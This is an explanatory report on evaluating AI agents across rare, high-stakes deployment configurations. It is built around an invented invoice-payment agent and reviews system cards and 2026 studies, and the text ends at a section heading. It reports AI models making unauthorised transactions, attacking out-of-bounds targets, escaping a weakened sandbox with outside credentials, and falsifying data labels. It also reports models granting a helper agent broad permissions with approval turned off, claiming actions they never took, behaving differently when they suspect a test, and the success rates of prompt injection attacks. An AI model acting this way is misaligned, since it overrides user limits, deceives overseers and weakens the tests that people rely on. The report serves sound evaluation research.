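# Testing AI Systems in Rare but High-Stakes Deployment Configurations

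## What a deployment configuration is, and why most go untested

Developers test AI models before release to decide whether a model is fit for release and what protections it needs. Each test gives the model a particular combination of instructions, tools and permissions. After release, companies and individual users run the same model with many other combinations. A few of these are rare but could lead to serious harm if the model failed. Testing for rare but high-stakes deployment configurations is the part of AI evaluation that deals with these cases.

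A deployment configuration is the full setup in which a model runs. It includes the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, context (the text the model is processing), network access and safeguards. Changing any one of these produces a different configuration, even if the model stays the same.

### The parts of a configuration

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a model alone as having no memory between calls and no ability to act. An agent is a model running in a loop. It reads the current state, picks an action, carries it out, looks at the result and picks again. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs the loop, passes on the model's tool calls and manages its context. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and scaffold together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in its engineering guide *Demystifying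 evals for AI agents*.

The consequences of a model's failure also depend on the system around it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that makes things up. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the refund system may pay out the wrong refund.

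A connector lets the model read from or act on an outside service, such as email or a payment system. Safeguards are the classifiers, filters and blocks that run outside the model, separate from any behavior it learned in training.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long job, context compaction replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a version that runs by default when the input passes 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The model writes a summary, and the system drops every message before it. If a manager told an invoice agent early in the day to hold all payments to one supplier, the agent still has that instruction after compaction only if the summary includes it. Developers can change the trigger point, to as low as 50,000 tokens, and replace the summarising instructions, so compaction adds further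 settings to the configuration.

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and grades the output. An evaluation suite is the set of these tests that a developer or outside evaluator runs on a model or system. This report is mostly about suites run before release.

Researchers have not agreed on one list of settings or on the terms for them. Wiedmann and colleagues vary five parts of an agent's configuration. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in high energy physics, separates six factors. It uses "scaffolding" to mean the prompt text, data and recipes that the agent receives at the start, while most other authors use the word to mean the software.

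### An invoice agent with 864 configurations

A company might use an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a supplier and enters it in the books. In some set-ups it also pays the invoice. Seven settings describe how the company runs the agent.

| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Connector set | files only; files and email; files, email and accounting; all of these plus payments | 4 |
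| Permission | read only; write with approval; write without approval | 3 |
| Context state | fresh; compacted; long but not yet compacted | 3 |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | standard; finance team's own version; month-end version that stresses speed | 3 |
| Model version | current; newly released | 2 |
| Network | company network only; open internet | 2 |
| Safeguards | full; reduced | 2 |

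Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 864 configurations. Every further setting multiplies that figure. If the agent also works in five languages, there are 4,320 configurations. Adding ten on/off switches to the original seven settings instead would give 884,736.

Some of the 864 configurations matter less than others. An agent with the payments connector and read-only permission can view payments but can't make any, so several of its configurations may be much alike in practice. In 72 of the 864, or one in twelve, the agent can make payments without anyone's approval.

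Full grids of this sort exist on a small scale. Wiedmann and colleagues ran all 432 combinations of their five settings, five times each, on four scientific tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. Their grid left out memory and the coordination of several agents. They also found that settings interact. Extra time mostly improved an agent's score only when the agent had enough information about the task, or a capable enough model, to use it. A tester who varies one setting at a time can miss such interactions.

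Microsoft's Payables Agent, a commercial counterpart to the agent in the example, reads PDF invoices from a mailbox and drafts entries for the accounts. It is more cautious than the invented agent because it never posts an invoice without explicit human approval, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. Microsoft tested it on hundreds of invoice scenarios that differed in vendor, format and complexity, but the settings around the agent vary too. Each customer's administrator chooses its permissions. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* adds that some steps that were compulsory in the public preview are to become optional depending on configuration, and that the company has validated the feature in English only, though customers can use it in other languages. The customer therefore chooses much of the configuration after the developer has finished testing. Nobody chooses the context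 state, which changes from fresh to compacted partway through a session.

### Rare and high-stakes are different things

A configuration is rare if it accounts for a small share of use. It is high-stakes if a failure in it would cause a large loss. Plenty of rare configurations are harmless, and some common ones are dangerous. One formula brings the two together:

expected loss per task = share of use × failure rate × loss per failure

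Share of use is the fraction of all tasks that run in the configuration, failure rate is the chance that one such task goes wrong, and loss per failure is the average damage when it does.

Some invented figures for the invoice agent illustrate this. Say the company processes 100,000 invoices a year, and 60% go through a configuration in which the agent drafts entries for a clerk to approve. One draft in 500 is wrong, and each error costs $20 to correct. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.002 × $20, or 2.4 cents per invoice, which is $2,400 a year. Another 0.1% go through a configuration with the payments connector, no approval step and a compacted context. If the failure rate is again one in 500, but each failure sends $40,000 to the wrong account, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.002 × $40,000, or 8 cents per invoice, which is $8,000 a year. The company uses the second configuration 600 times less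 often, but the expected loss from it is more than three times as large.

The company would also find it hard to learn this from experience. Only 100 invoices a year go through the dangerous configuration, so at one failure in 500 there is about an 82% chance of a year with no failures. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how access to tools affects agents' safety, warns of the same problem. In its experiments, agents committed no violations in baseline chatbot settings but did under stress tests. Everyday users may rarely encounter ambiguity, pressure to get results and authority to act all at once, so they may mistake a long run of good behaviour for proof of safety. The study's scenarios were deliberately harsh, so its violation rates are higher than ordinary use would produce.

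A company can usually read the share of use from its logs and estimate the loss from its accounts, but it needs testing to find the formula's third term, the failure rate. In the example, a true failure rate of one in 50 would raise the expected yearly loss from $8,000 to $80,000, so expected loss can help rank configurations for testing.

One weakness of the formula is that it uses averages. It treats a guaranteed loss of $8,000 and a one-in-five chance of losing $40,000 as equal, though the second is worse for a firm that could not survive the larger loss. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators name some failures as unacceptable regardless of the system's overall performance, and keep fixing and retesting until the ones they find are gone.

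*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how rare high-stakes conditions are in real use. It covers 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public programming interface, where each call is one action by an agent. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while finance and other business uses made up a few percent each at most. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The percentages are rough because Anthropic's own model assigned the labels and the company could not always tell a real transaction from a simulated one.

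How often a configuration is used also changes over time, so one that was rare when the tests ran may be common a year later. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%.

### Three gaps in testing

"Untested" can mean that the test suite never ran a configuration, ran it too few times to support any conclusion, or ran it in a form unlike the one in deployment.

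Suppose the invoice agent's test suite includes payments, but always with an approval step. Payments without approval are then never tested, and more runs with approval provide no direct evidence about them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that such gaps are hard to close because measuring a new kind of misbehaviour takes a new evaluation, and somebody has to know which harm to look for. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), lists overly narrow test suites among the reasons failures after release can surprise developers.

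Suppose the testers add the missing condition and run it 50 times without a failure. If the true failure rate is one in 500, they would get this result about 90% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the agent is safe to leave alone with the payments. Fifty is a realistic number. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is sensible early in development, when each change to an agent has a large and visible effect, but is far too few to detect rare failures. Even much larger samples can miss them. OpenAI states that its method, which replays past conversations with a new model, can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

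Running each configuration only a few times also makes ordinary scores imprecise. Wiedmann and colleagues found that, among runs in which the system genuinely attempted the task, about 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Even with five runs per configuration, the margins of error were wide.

Repeating a test won't reveal failures that depend on conditions the test leaves out. For example, the test version of a payment service might answer every request at once, while the real one sometimes times out, and the agent then has to work out whether the payment went through before trying again. An evaluator could run thousands of payments against the test version without ever seeing the agent pay twice after a timeout. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the live system's tools, filters, memory and session history, and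 to connect to outside services in the same way the live system does.

Compacted contexts are hard to reproduce accurately in a test. A tester can write a plausible summary by hand, but it may differ from what the real system would produce. OpenAI's *Compaction* documents a version in which the compacted item is opaque and not meant for people to interpret, so a tester can't readily check what information it retains.

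The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluations, it labelled real traffic as an evaluation 5.4% of the time and traditional test sets almost 100% of the time.

A configuration may need a new test case, more runs of an existing one, a more faithful test environment, or all three. Coverage, the share of a stated set of conditions that a test suite has exercised, can overstate how well a configuration has been tested, because a condition can count as covered after one run in an environment that imitates it poorly.

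### Why suites stay with common settings

Cost is the most obvious reason. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected prices for running one agent once through well-known sets of software tasks. A pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, cost between $715 and $935 depending on the model, and a pass over another set reached $2,270. Each price is for a single configuration. Repeating the SWE-bench pass for 864 configurations would cost roughly $620,000 to $810,000, and repeating each five times would cost more than $3 million. Invoice tasks would have a different price, perhaps a much lower one, but it would still be multiplied by the number of configurations and repeats. *EarlyEval* proposes stopping a run once its outcome looks clear, which removes 13% to 26% of the steps, a useful saving but not nearly enough to pay for a full grid. A covering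 array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values of any two or three settings, saves far more.

The total also depends on what testers choose to cover. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is a public comparison of agents. Its 21,730 runs covered nine models and nine sets of tasks and cost about $40,000, or under $2 each. That breadth helps readers compare models, but it leaves little money for varying the conditions around each one.

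Comparing models is another reason to keep test conditions fixed. If one model ran with a compacted context and another with a fresh one, nobody could tell which model was better. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, lists comparability as a design principle for tests, along with cost control and external validity, which means that test conditions should reflect real use. Comparability and external validity conflict, because the more closely a test copies one company's deployment, the harder it is to compare the result with anyone else's. Singapore AISI lists this problem as unsolved.

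In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that each of the nine sets of tasks in their leaderboard data had been run with only two or three of the 13 scaffolds. Adding tasks is often easier than adding scaffolds, but they estimated that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the uncertainty came from the small number of scaffolds.

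Tooling narrows the choice further, because a tester can only run what the test software supports. *Compaction*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, lists providers' own compaction as available for only some OpenAI and Anthropic models. Connectors to a company's payment system usually have to be custom-built, as does a sealed copy of that system in which mistakes lose no real money. Grading has a similar effect. NAAIMES warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. A machine can easily check whether an invoice total matches, for example, but deciding whether the agent should have stopped and asked somebody usually takes more judgement.

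It makes sense to test common configurations because they account for most of the work, and a suite that skipped them would miss most everyday failures. Evaluators with little money also have little guidance on what else to include, and NAAIMES calls it an open question which items they should prioritise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice, which is to settle first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper where they find something. For the invoice agent, the decision might be whether to remove the approval step from payments. A suite made up of approved payments in fresh sessions would be cheap to run and easy to compare across models, but it would not include any payments made without approval, which the company was about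 to allow.

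## What present evaluation suites test and leave out

Developers report their safety tests in a system card, which they publish when they release a model. For outside readers, it is usually the best record of the test conditions behind a safety score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026 and describes dozens of tests in varying detail.

### The conditions behind published scores

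The table lists eight of the tests in the Astra card. A dash means the condition is missing from the test's description. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Two outside evaluators, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI, ran the last two tests.

| Test | Tools and scaffold | Safeguards and instructions | Network | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests based on real chats | – | Safeguards off | – | Graded on the final response |
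| Reaction to a blocked command | Office tasks, with Codex's automatic review of commands | Safeguards off | – | Starts just after the block |
| Hacking tasks with decoy targets | Hacking benchmark with two planted services | Safeguards off | – | – |
| Work in office software | Email, messaging, browser, project and sales software | With and without a policy on asking for approval | – | – |
| Message board with improper instructions | Browser | – | No internet; simulated board | – |
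| Replay of employees' coding tasks | Codex's real scaffold, with simulated tool responses | Codex's real system prompt | – | One new turn by the model |
| Hidden instructions in outside content (Gray Swan) | Coding, computer use and other tools | Safeguards on | – | Up to 15 attempts per scenario |
| Hacking tasks with internet apparently on (UK AISI) | All tools simulated by other models | Two sets of instructions: internet not mentioned, or more explicitly ruled out | No real network | – |

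Only two of the eight descriptions give the network setting, and none gives a limit on steps or time or mentions context compaction. A company whose invoice agent works through long, summarised sessions therefore can't tell how well the scores apply to that agent. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, because longer runs, more prompting or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that its tests did not. Reported conditions can also be wrong. Three weeks after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding a misconfiguration in the earlier runs.

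The office software test most closely resembles the invoice agent's work. OpenAI gave the model ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counted how often it did something the user had not intended. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these are not rates for everyday work. OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users, but a company that builds its own invoice agent may write its own instructions, and would then have no reason to assume the lower rate.

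OpenAI ran several tests with the safeguards off to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. This is sensible, because a filter can hide a flaw in the model until somebody gets past the filter. But such tests provide little evidence about how the model and its safeguards work together. For example, a filter might stop the invoice agent halfway through a batch of payments, and the agent would then have to work out which ones had gone through. OpenAI also ran its deception tests without the standard developer prompt that its own products include to discourage deception, but it ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. The scores in one card therefore don't all describe the same system.

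Small differences in instructions can matter as much as safeguards. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500. A suite with only the second wording would have measured a rate of 0.4% instead of 12%. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI has not yet established how far this affected the model's actions.

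The replay of employees' coding tasks also showed that an agent can change its own configuration or another agent's. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 replayed tasks. In one of those 34, the user had asked for an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available action across its chat, source-control and task-system connections, turned off approval for individual actions and put it on a schedule. An administrator who had chosen and tested a narrower set of permissions would have ended up with a configuration that nobody had tested.

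In internal testing, OpenAI noticed agents communicating with other agents that worked for the same user in the same Codex scaffold. It acknowledges that none of the card's measurements shows how often this happens. A company that used one agent to read invoices and another to pay them would have a similar arrangement.

### One model released in several forms

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos.

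When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A Fable user can therefore receive work from two models in one project. Tests that call the underlying model with the classifiers off don't test this switch between models.

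Anthropic also put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), where most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Ordinary tests would rarely produce such demanding conditions. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

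Outside evaluators do not always test the model that customers get. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's newsletter review of the later system card, notes that the research organisation METR had an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Using a stronger version is a cautious way to test for dangerous capabilities, but it is less useful for predicting how the released version will handle a supplier's invoice, since later training may have changed the model's habits as well as its abilities.

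Some model cards give less detail because they rely on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card, for instance, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for its evaluation approach.

### Configurations lost to convenience

Tests omit some things because of their purpose and others because of time limits or software. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what developers and users want. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's side.

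The Anthropic team tested OpenAI's models through the programming interface (API) that developers use, not through ChatGPT, so its results leave out the extra instructions and filters that ChatGPT can include. Both companies also relaxed some of the safety filters on their APIs so that the tests could run. These choices suited the aim of studying the models rather than the products built on them. They also revealed behaviour that a test of ChatGPT might have missed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when a system prompt encouraged it, and any developer can write a system prompt through the API.

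Bowman and colleagues left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's testing software supported best. They also had to drop any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither omission was based on how likely or how harmful a failure would be. For the models they did test, they started their main audit from 250 prompts that they call a fairly arbitrary set. They ran about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, and they warn that only clear differences between models mean much, not the absolute scores.

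Time limits also restrict what evaluations cover. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the evaluation window was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. UK AISI tested whether a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning, but could not complete the tests in which Astra worked as an agent. It relied on four tests without agentic work, which left out the conditions closest to a deployment with tools.

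Evaluation suites may also drop a test because models have become too good at it. OpenAI retired its "Connectors" test, which measured resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads). Recent models had saturated the test, with nearly all of them scoring close to the maximum. Astra resisted OpenAI's newer automated prompt injection attacks 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan's attacks were more effective. It estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases. A saturated test is of little use for ranking models, but it can still show that a new version has got worse, so a company that connects its invoice agent to a mailbox would have good reason to keep running a saturated prompt injection test.

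Planned configurations sometimes drop out during testing. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) tested agents for coding, financial advice and medical triage. Experts write the traps, scoring guidelines and audit rules in advance, and software applies them repeatedly without a person in each run. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software ran the tests, so he has an interest in the method looking good.

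Three subject areas, four agent models and five evaluator models make 60 possible combinations. Bousetouane planned 50 configurations to limit the cost, and completed 47 because a model provider was persistently unavailable for the other three. Each completed configuration had ten runs of 50 turns, for a total of 23,500 turns. Most combinations appeared only once, and he treats comparisons between them as indicative.

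Three lost configurations out of 50 is a small number, and he reports the loss openly. Whether it matters depends on the reason for the outage. If a provider happened to be down that week, the remaining 47 probably represent the plan fairly. If long sessions with a particular model tend to overload the provider, the study has lost the configurations that would test how an agent copes with interrupted service. The invoice agent would meet the same outages in real use, possibly between sending a payment and recording it.

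A description of the test should also name the evaluator, because an agent's score in the completed runs depended partly on which model marked it. The smallest evaluator model gave a median score of 7.76 and the largest gave 6.27. Comparing an agent's claims with the record of its actions gave more reliable results. Some agents claimed to have logged or updated something without ever calling the tool that does it. An invoice agent with this fault could tell a manager that it had put a supplier on hold when it had not.

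### SafeAudit: measuring what a benchmark misses

Listing the situations missing from a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) is much harder than listing the models nobody tested, because there is no complete list of situations to compare it with. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this called SafeAudit, which generates new cases and checks whether the lessons of the old benchmark would have prevented the failures in them. It would work as follows for a benchmark that covered the invoice agent.

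1. A language model receives the list of the agent's tools and proposes workflows in which something could go wrong. Each workflow has a user's goal, a chain of tool calls and a point of failure. The agent might look up a supplier, find two with similar names, pick the first without asking and pay it.
2. The model turns each workflow into specific cases. It varies the user's job, the business and how much the user leaves to the agent's discretion. Chen and colleagues generated 25 workflows with 20 cases each, or 500 cases.
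3. A model reads each case in the existing benchmark and writes a safety rule that would prevent that failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". An algorithm picks a small group of rules that covers the benchmark, and a person removes duplicates. In the study this left between 7 and 20 rules for each environment, meaning a particular set of tools such as email or travel booking.
4. The testers add the rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time. After each addition they rerun the cases that are still unsafe, and they drop any case that the agent now handles safely.
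5. The testers count the cases that are still unsafe after the last rule.

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after all the rules ÷ all cases generated

For this rate, two failures are alike if the same rule fixes both. A supplier mix-up already in the benchmark should have produced a rule such as "MUST ask the user when a search returns more than one supplier", which should also prevent the new mix-up. Comparing the wording of cases would be less reliable, since two very different requests can expose the same weakness.

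Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to three benchmarks and 12 environments, and report that the benchmarks left more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered. In the email environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rate was 56.4%, or 282 of the 500 cases. Compared with two other ways of generating 500 cases, SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of 36 combinations of environment and agent. In one failure it found, which would be costly in accounts work, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious, thread.

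### How much weight the 20% figure can bear

SafeAudit's uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% across the 36 combinations and was above 20% in 19 of them. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, the rate was below 20% in every environment with every agent.

The rate also depends heavily on the agent, although it is meant to measure the benchmark. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all small models from 2024. In the banking environment, the nearest to the invoice agent, the rate was 37.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only 6.6% for GPT-5. GPT-5 stayed between 6.6% and 13.4% in all five environments where it was tested, while Qwen3-32B, another newer model, ranged from 27.8% to 46.4%. A more capable agent handles more of the new cases safely, with or without help from the rules, so the same benchmark looks more complete.

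The rate is also hard to interpret because its denominator consists of cases that a model wrote, not a sample of what users ask for. The model was instructed to discard failures that a simple rule would block. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that an agent that passes the benchmark will fail a fifth of the time in use, or that the benchmark lacks a fifth of all possible failures, which nobody can count.

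An uncovered case may not be new, because the agent may have had a suitable rule and failed to follow it. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the uncovered cases by how the fault arose, at what stage, and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of these cases were new in at least one of these respects. Chen and colleagues put the share of novel patterns at about 11%, which is probably a better guide than 20% to what the benchmarks lack, though it also rests on a model's judgement.

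The main judge of which actions were unsafe was also a model, a small one with 91.5% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 as the judge, the email figure fell from 56.4% to 45.8% and the banking figure rose from 37.8% to 43.6%. SafeAudit still found more uncovered cases than simple prompting in all four environments they compared this way, so the finding that it exposes extra failures seems more reliable than any particular percentage.

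The testers rerun each unsafe case after every new rule and remove it permanently after one safe result, which lowers the figure. The email environment had 12 rules. If the rules had no effect and the runs were independent, a case that the agent fails half the time would have about a one-in-4,000 chance of remaining after all 12 reruns. The final count therefore consists mostly of failures that happen nearly every time.

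The results are good evidence that these benchmarks miss real failures, but weak evidence of how many they miss. SafeAudit varies the user's request and the order of tool calls but keeps the environment and its tools the same. For the invoice agent, it might produce hundreds of ways to pay the wrong supplier, all in a fresh session with the same permissions and safeguards. Such an audit could find no failures and still leave most of the 864 configurations untested.

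### What official guidance asks for

Many of the tests in the Astra card fall short of Singapore AISI's advice to copy the live system's conditions, because they test a model rather than a system. In its July 2026 guide, the institute asks evaluators to consider which risks remain with the current safeguards in place and which would appear if those safeguards failed. Answering both questions would require testing with the safeguards on and with them off.

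The guide also calls for isolating tests so that they can't affect live systems or connected services, but isolation can make tests less realistic. An invoice agent working in a sealed copy of the payment system can't send real money to the wrong account, but the copy may lack the delays and odd replies of the real system. Singapore AISI recommends reproducing the outputs of outside tools faithfully, and its list of risks for agents includes tools that return malformed results or stop working. An evaluator could make an isolated test more realistic by having the copy of the payment system time out or send garbled replies in some runs.

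The guide recommends mapping all the categories and variations of cases first, then picking a suitable number from each and deliberately including edge cases for higher-risk systems. Evaluators can start with a small sample and expand it once they have fixed the early problems. The guide also calls for testing to continue after release, because integrations and patterns of use change. It suggests that pre-release testing should produce a set of tests to rerun later and triggers for rerunning them.

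This advice is not binding, and it leaves the hardest decision to the evaluator. For the invoice agent, a team could map the seven settings and test every value at least once with four well-chosen configurations, since no setting has more than four values. Such a suite would include the payments connector, writing without approval and a compacted context, but it might never test all three together.

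## How much results change from one configuration to another

If a safety result from one configuration held in all the others, the company with the invoice agent would need only a few tests. It could test payments with approval in a fresh session, then rely on the result for payments without approval in a compacted session. Several 2026 studies checked whether results carry over by giving the same models the same tasks in different configurations.

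### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks and scored 60,112 responses. Each model answered the questions by direct API call and through three scaffolds.

- In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The tools here were only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
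- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the answers in a final call.

The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench together), and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users because of the opinions they express. A model scores higher on the refusal benchmark when it refuses unsafe requests and accepts safe ones that look unsafe.

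Before collecting the data, Gringras registered his hypotheses and set a margin of 2 percentage points, below which he would treat two set-ups as equivalent. Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold, so both scaffolds were within the margin. With map-reduce, 68.6% were safe, which is 7.3 points lower than with direct calls, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

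The results for each benchmark are less reassuring about the multi-agent scaffold and ReAct. The table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve changes met the test for equivalence. The multi-agent scaffold's overall change was small because losses on one benchmark offset gains on others. On bias questions where the passage gave a clear answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because the critic, which had instructions to look for bias, pushed the models towards saying that they could not tell. If a company added a second agent to review payments, that agent might similarly hold up valid ones.

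Much of the improvement in refusals under map-reduce came from models refusing fewer safe requests, but Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe ones, 83.2% compared with 94.4% for direct calls.

### What map-reduce removed from the question

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but models usually left out the answer options when they split a question into parts. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of which had options in the original question. In those 75 runs, the options reached none of the first worker calls (each worker call answers one part), three of the second and five of the third. The final call received the full question, so it had to choose an option based on answers that were usually written without the options.

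Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions can change a score even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. On a general knowledge test, however, accuracy fell from 85.4% with options to 76.2% without. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form to Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect both the format and the scoring method.

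Gringras tested how much of the map-reduce loss came from the missing options by restoring them in every worker call for 200 bias and misconception questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers by direct call, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored, which recovered 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The restored calls also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself, so the experiment can't cleanly divide the loss between the format and the model's reasoning.

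Part of the 7.3-point fall is therefore a measurement effect, because real users seldom supply a list of answers for a scaffold to lose. But a scaffold can lose other information in the same way. If a manager asks an agent to pay this week's invoices, except any from a supplier whose bank details have changed, a worker call that receives only "find the account number for this supplier" lacks the exception. In Gringras's traces, key terms from the system prompt appeared in every worker call, while the options, which were in the user's message, rarely did. A rule in the invoice agent's system prompt might therefore reach the worker calls even when the same rule in a user's request would be lost.

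Two scaffolds that both use map-reduce can lower accuracy by very different amounts. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 28 points in Gringras's version and by 4 points in a version built with LangChain, a popular agent toolkit. In the LangChain version, the workers also received the original question.

### The case for testing few configurations, and the reply

Gringras's results also provide an argument for testing few configurations. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. A developer with a small budget might conclude that adding a benchmark would be more useful than adding a scaffold.

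However, the two percentages are a poor guide to that choice. The benchmark figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tests. With direct calls, models gave a safe answer to 90.8% of the bias questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. The scaffold figure is small partly because each answer is scored as either safe or unsafe, and such scores vary a great deal from question to question. A fall of seven points in one set-up out of four accounts for only about half a percent of the total variance, though a company would notice it.

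The average also hides changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, while the average across the five models with sycophancy results barely changed. DeepSeek's score on the misconception questions rose by 9.7 points with the multi-agent scaffold and fell by 37.8 with map-reduce. Because a company uses a particular model in a particular scaffold, it can learn little from the average about how that pair will perform.

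The study has limits as evidence about agents. Its benchmarks are proxies that consist of questions about bias, misconceptions, opinions and refusals, and none involves an agent taking an action with consequences. Gringras is the only author, and he built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce loss is still clear at 5.6 points, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. He has released the code and says that an independent team should repeat the work using a different model. The finding of large, model-specific changes seems well supported, since they appear in several models and benchmarks, but their exact sizes may not hold for newer models or for scaffolds with real tools.

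### Components that help in one combination and hurt in another

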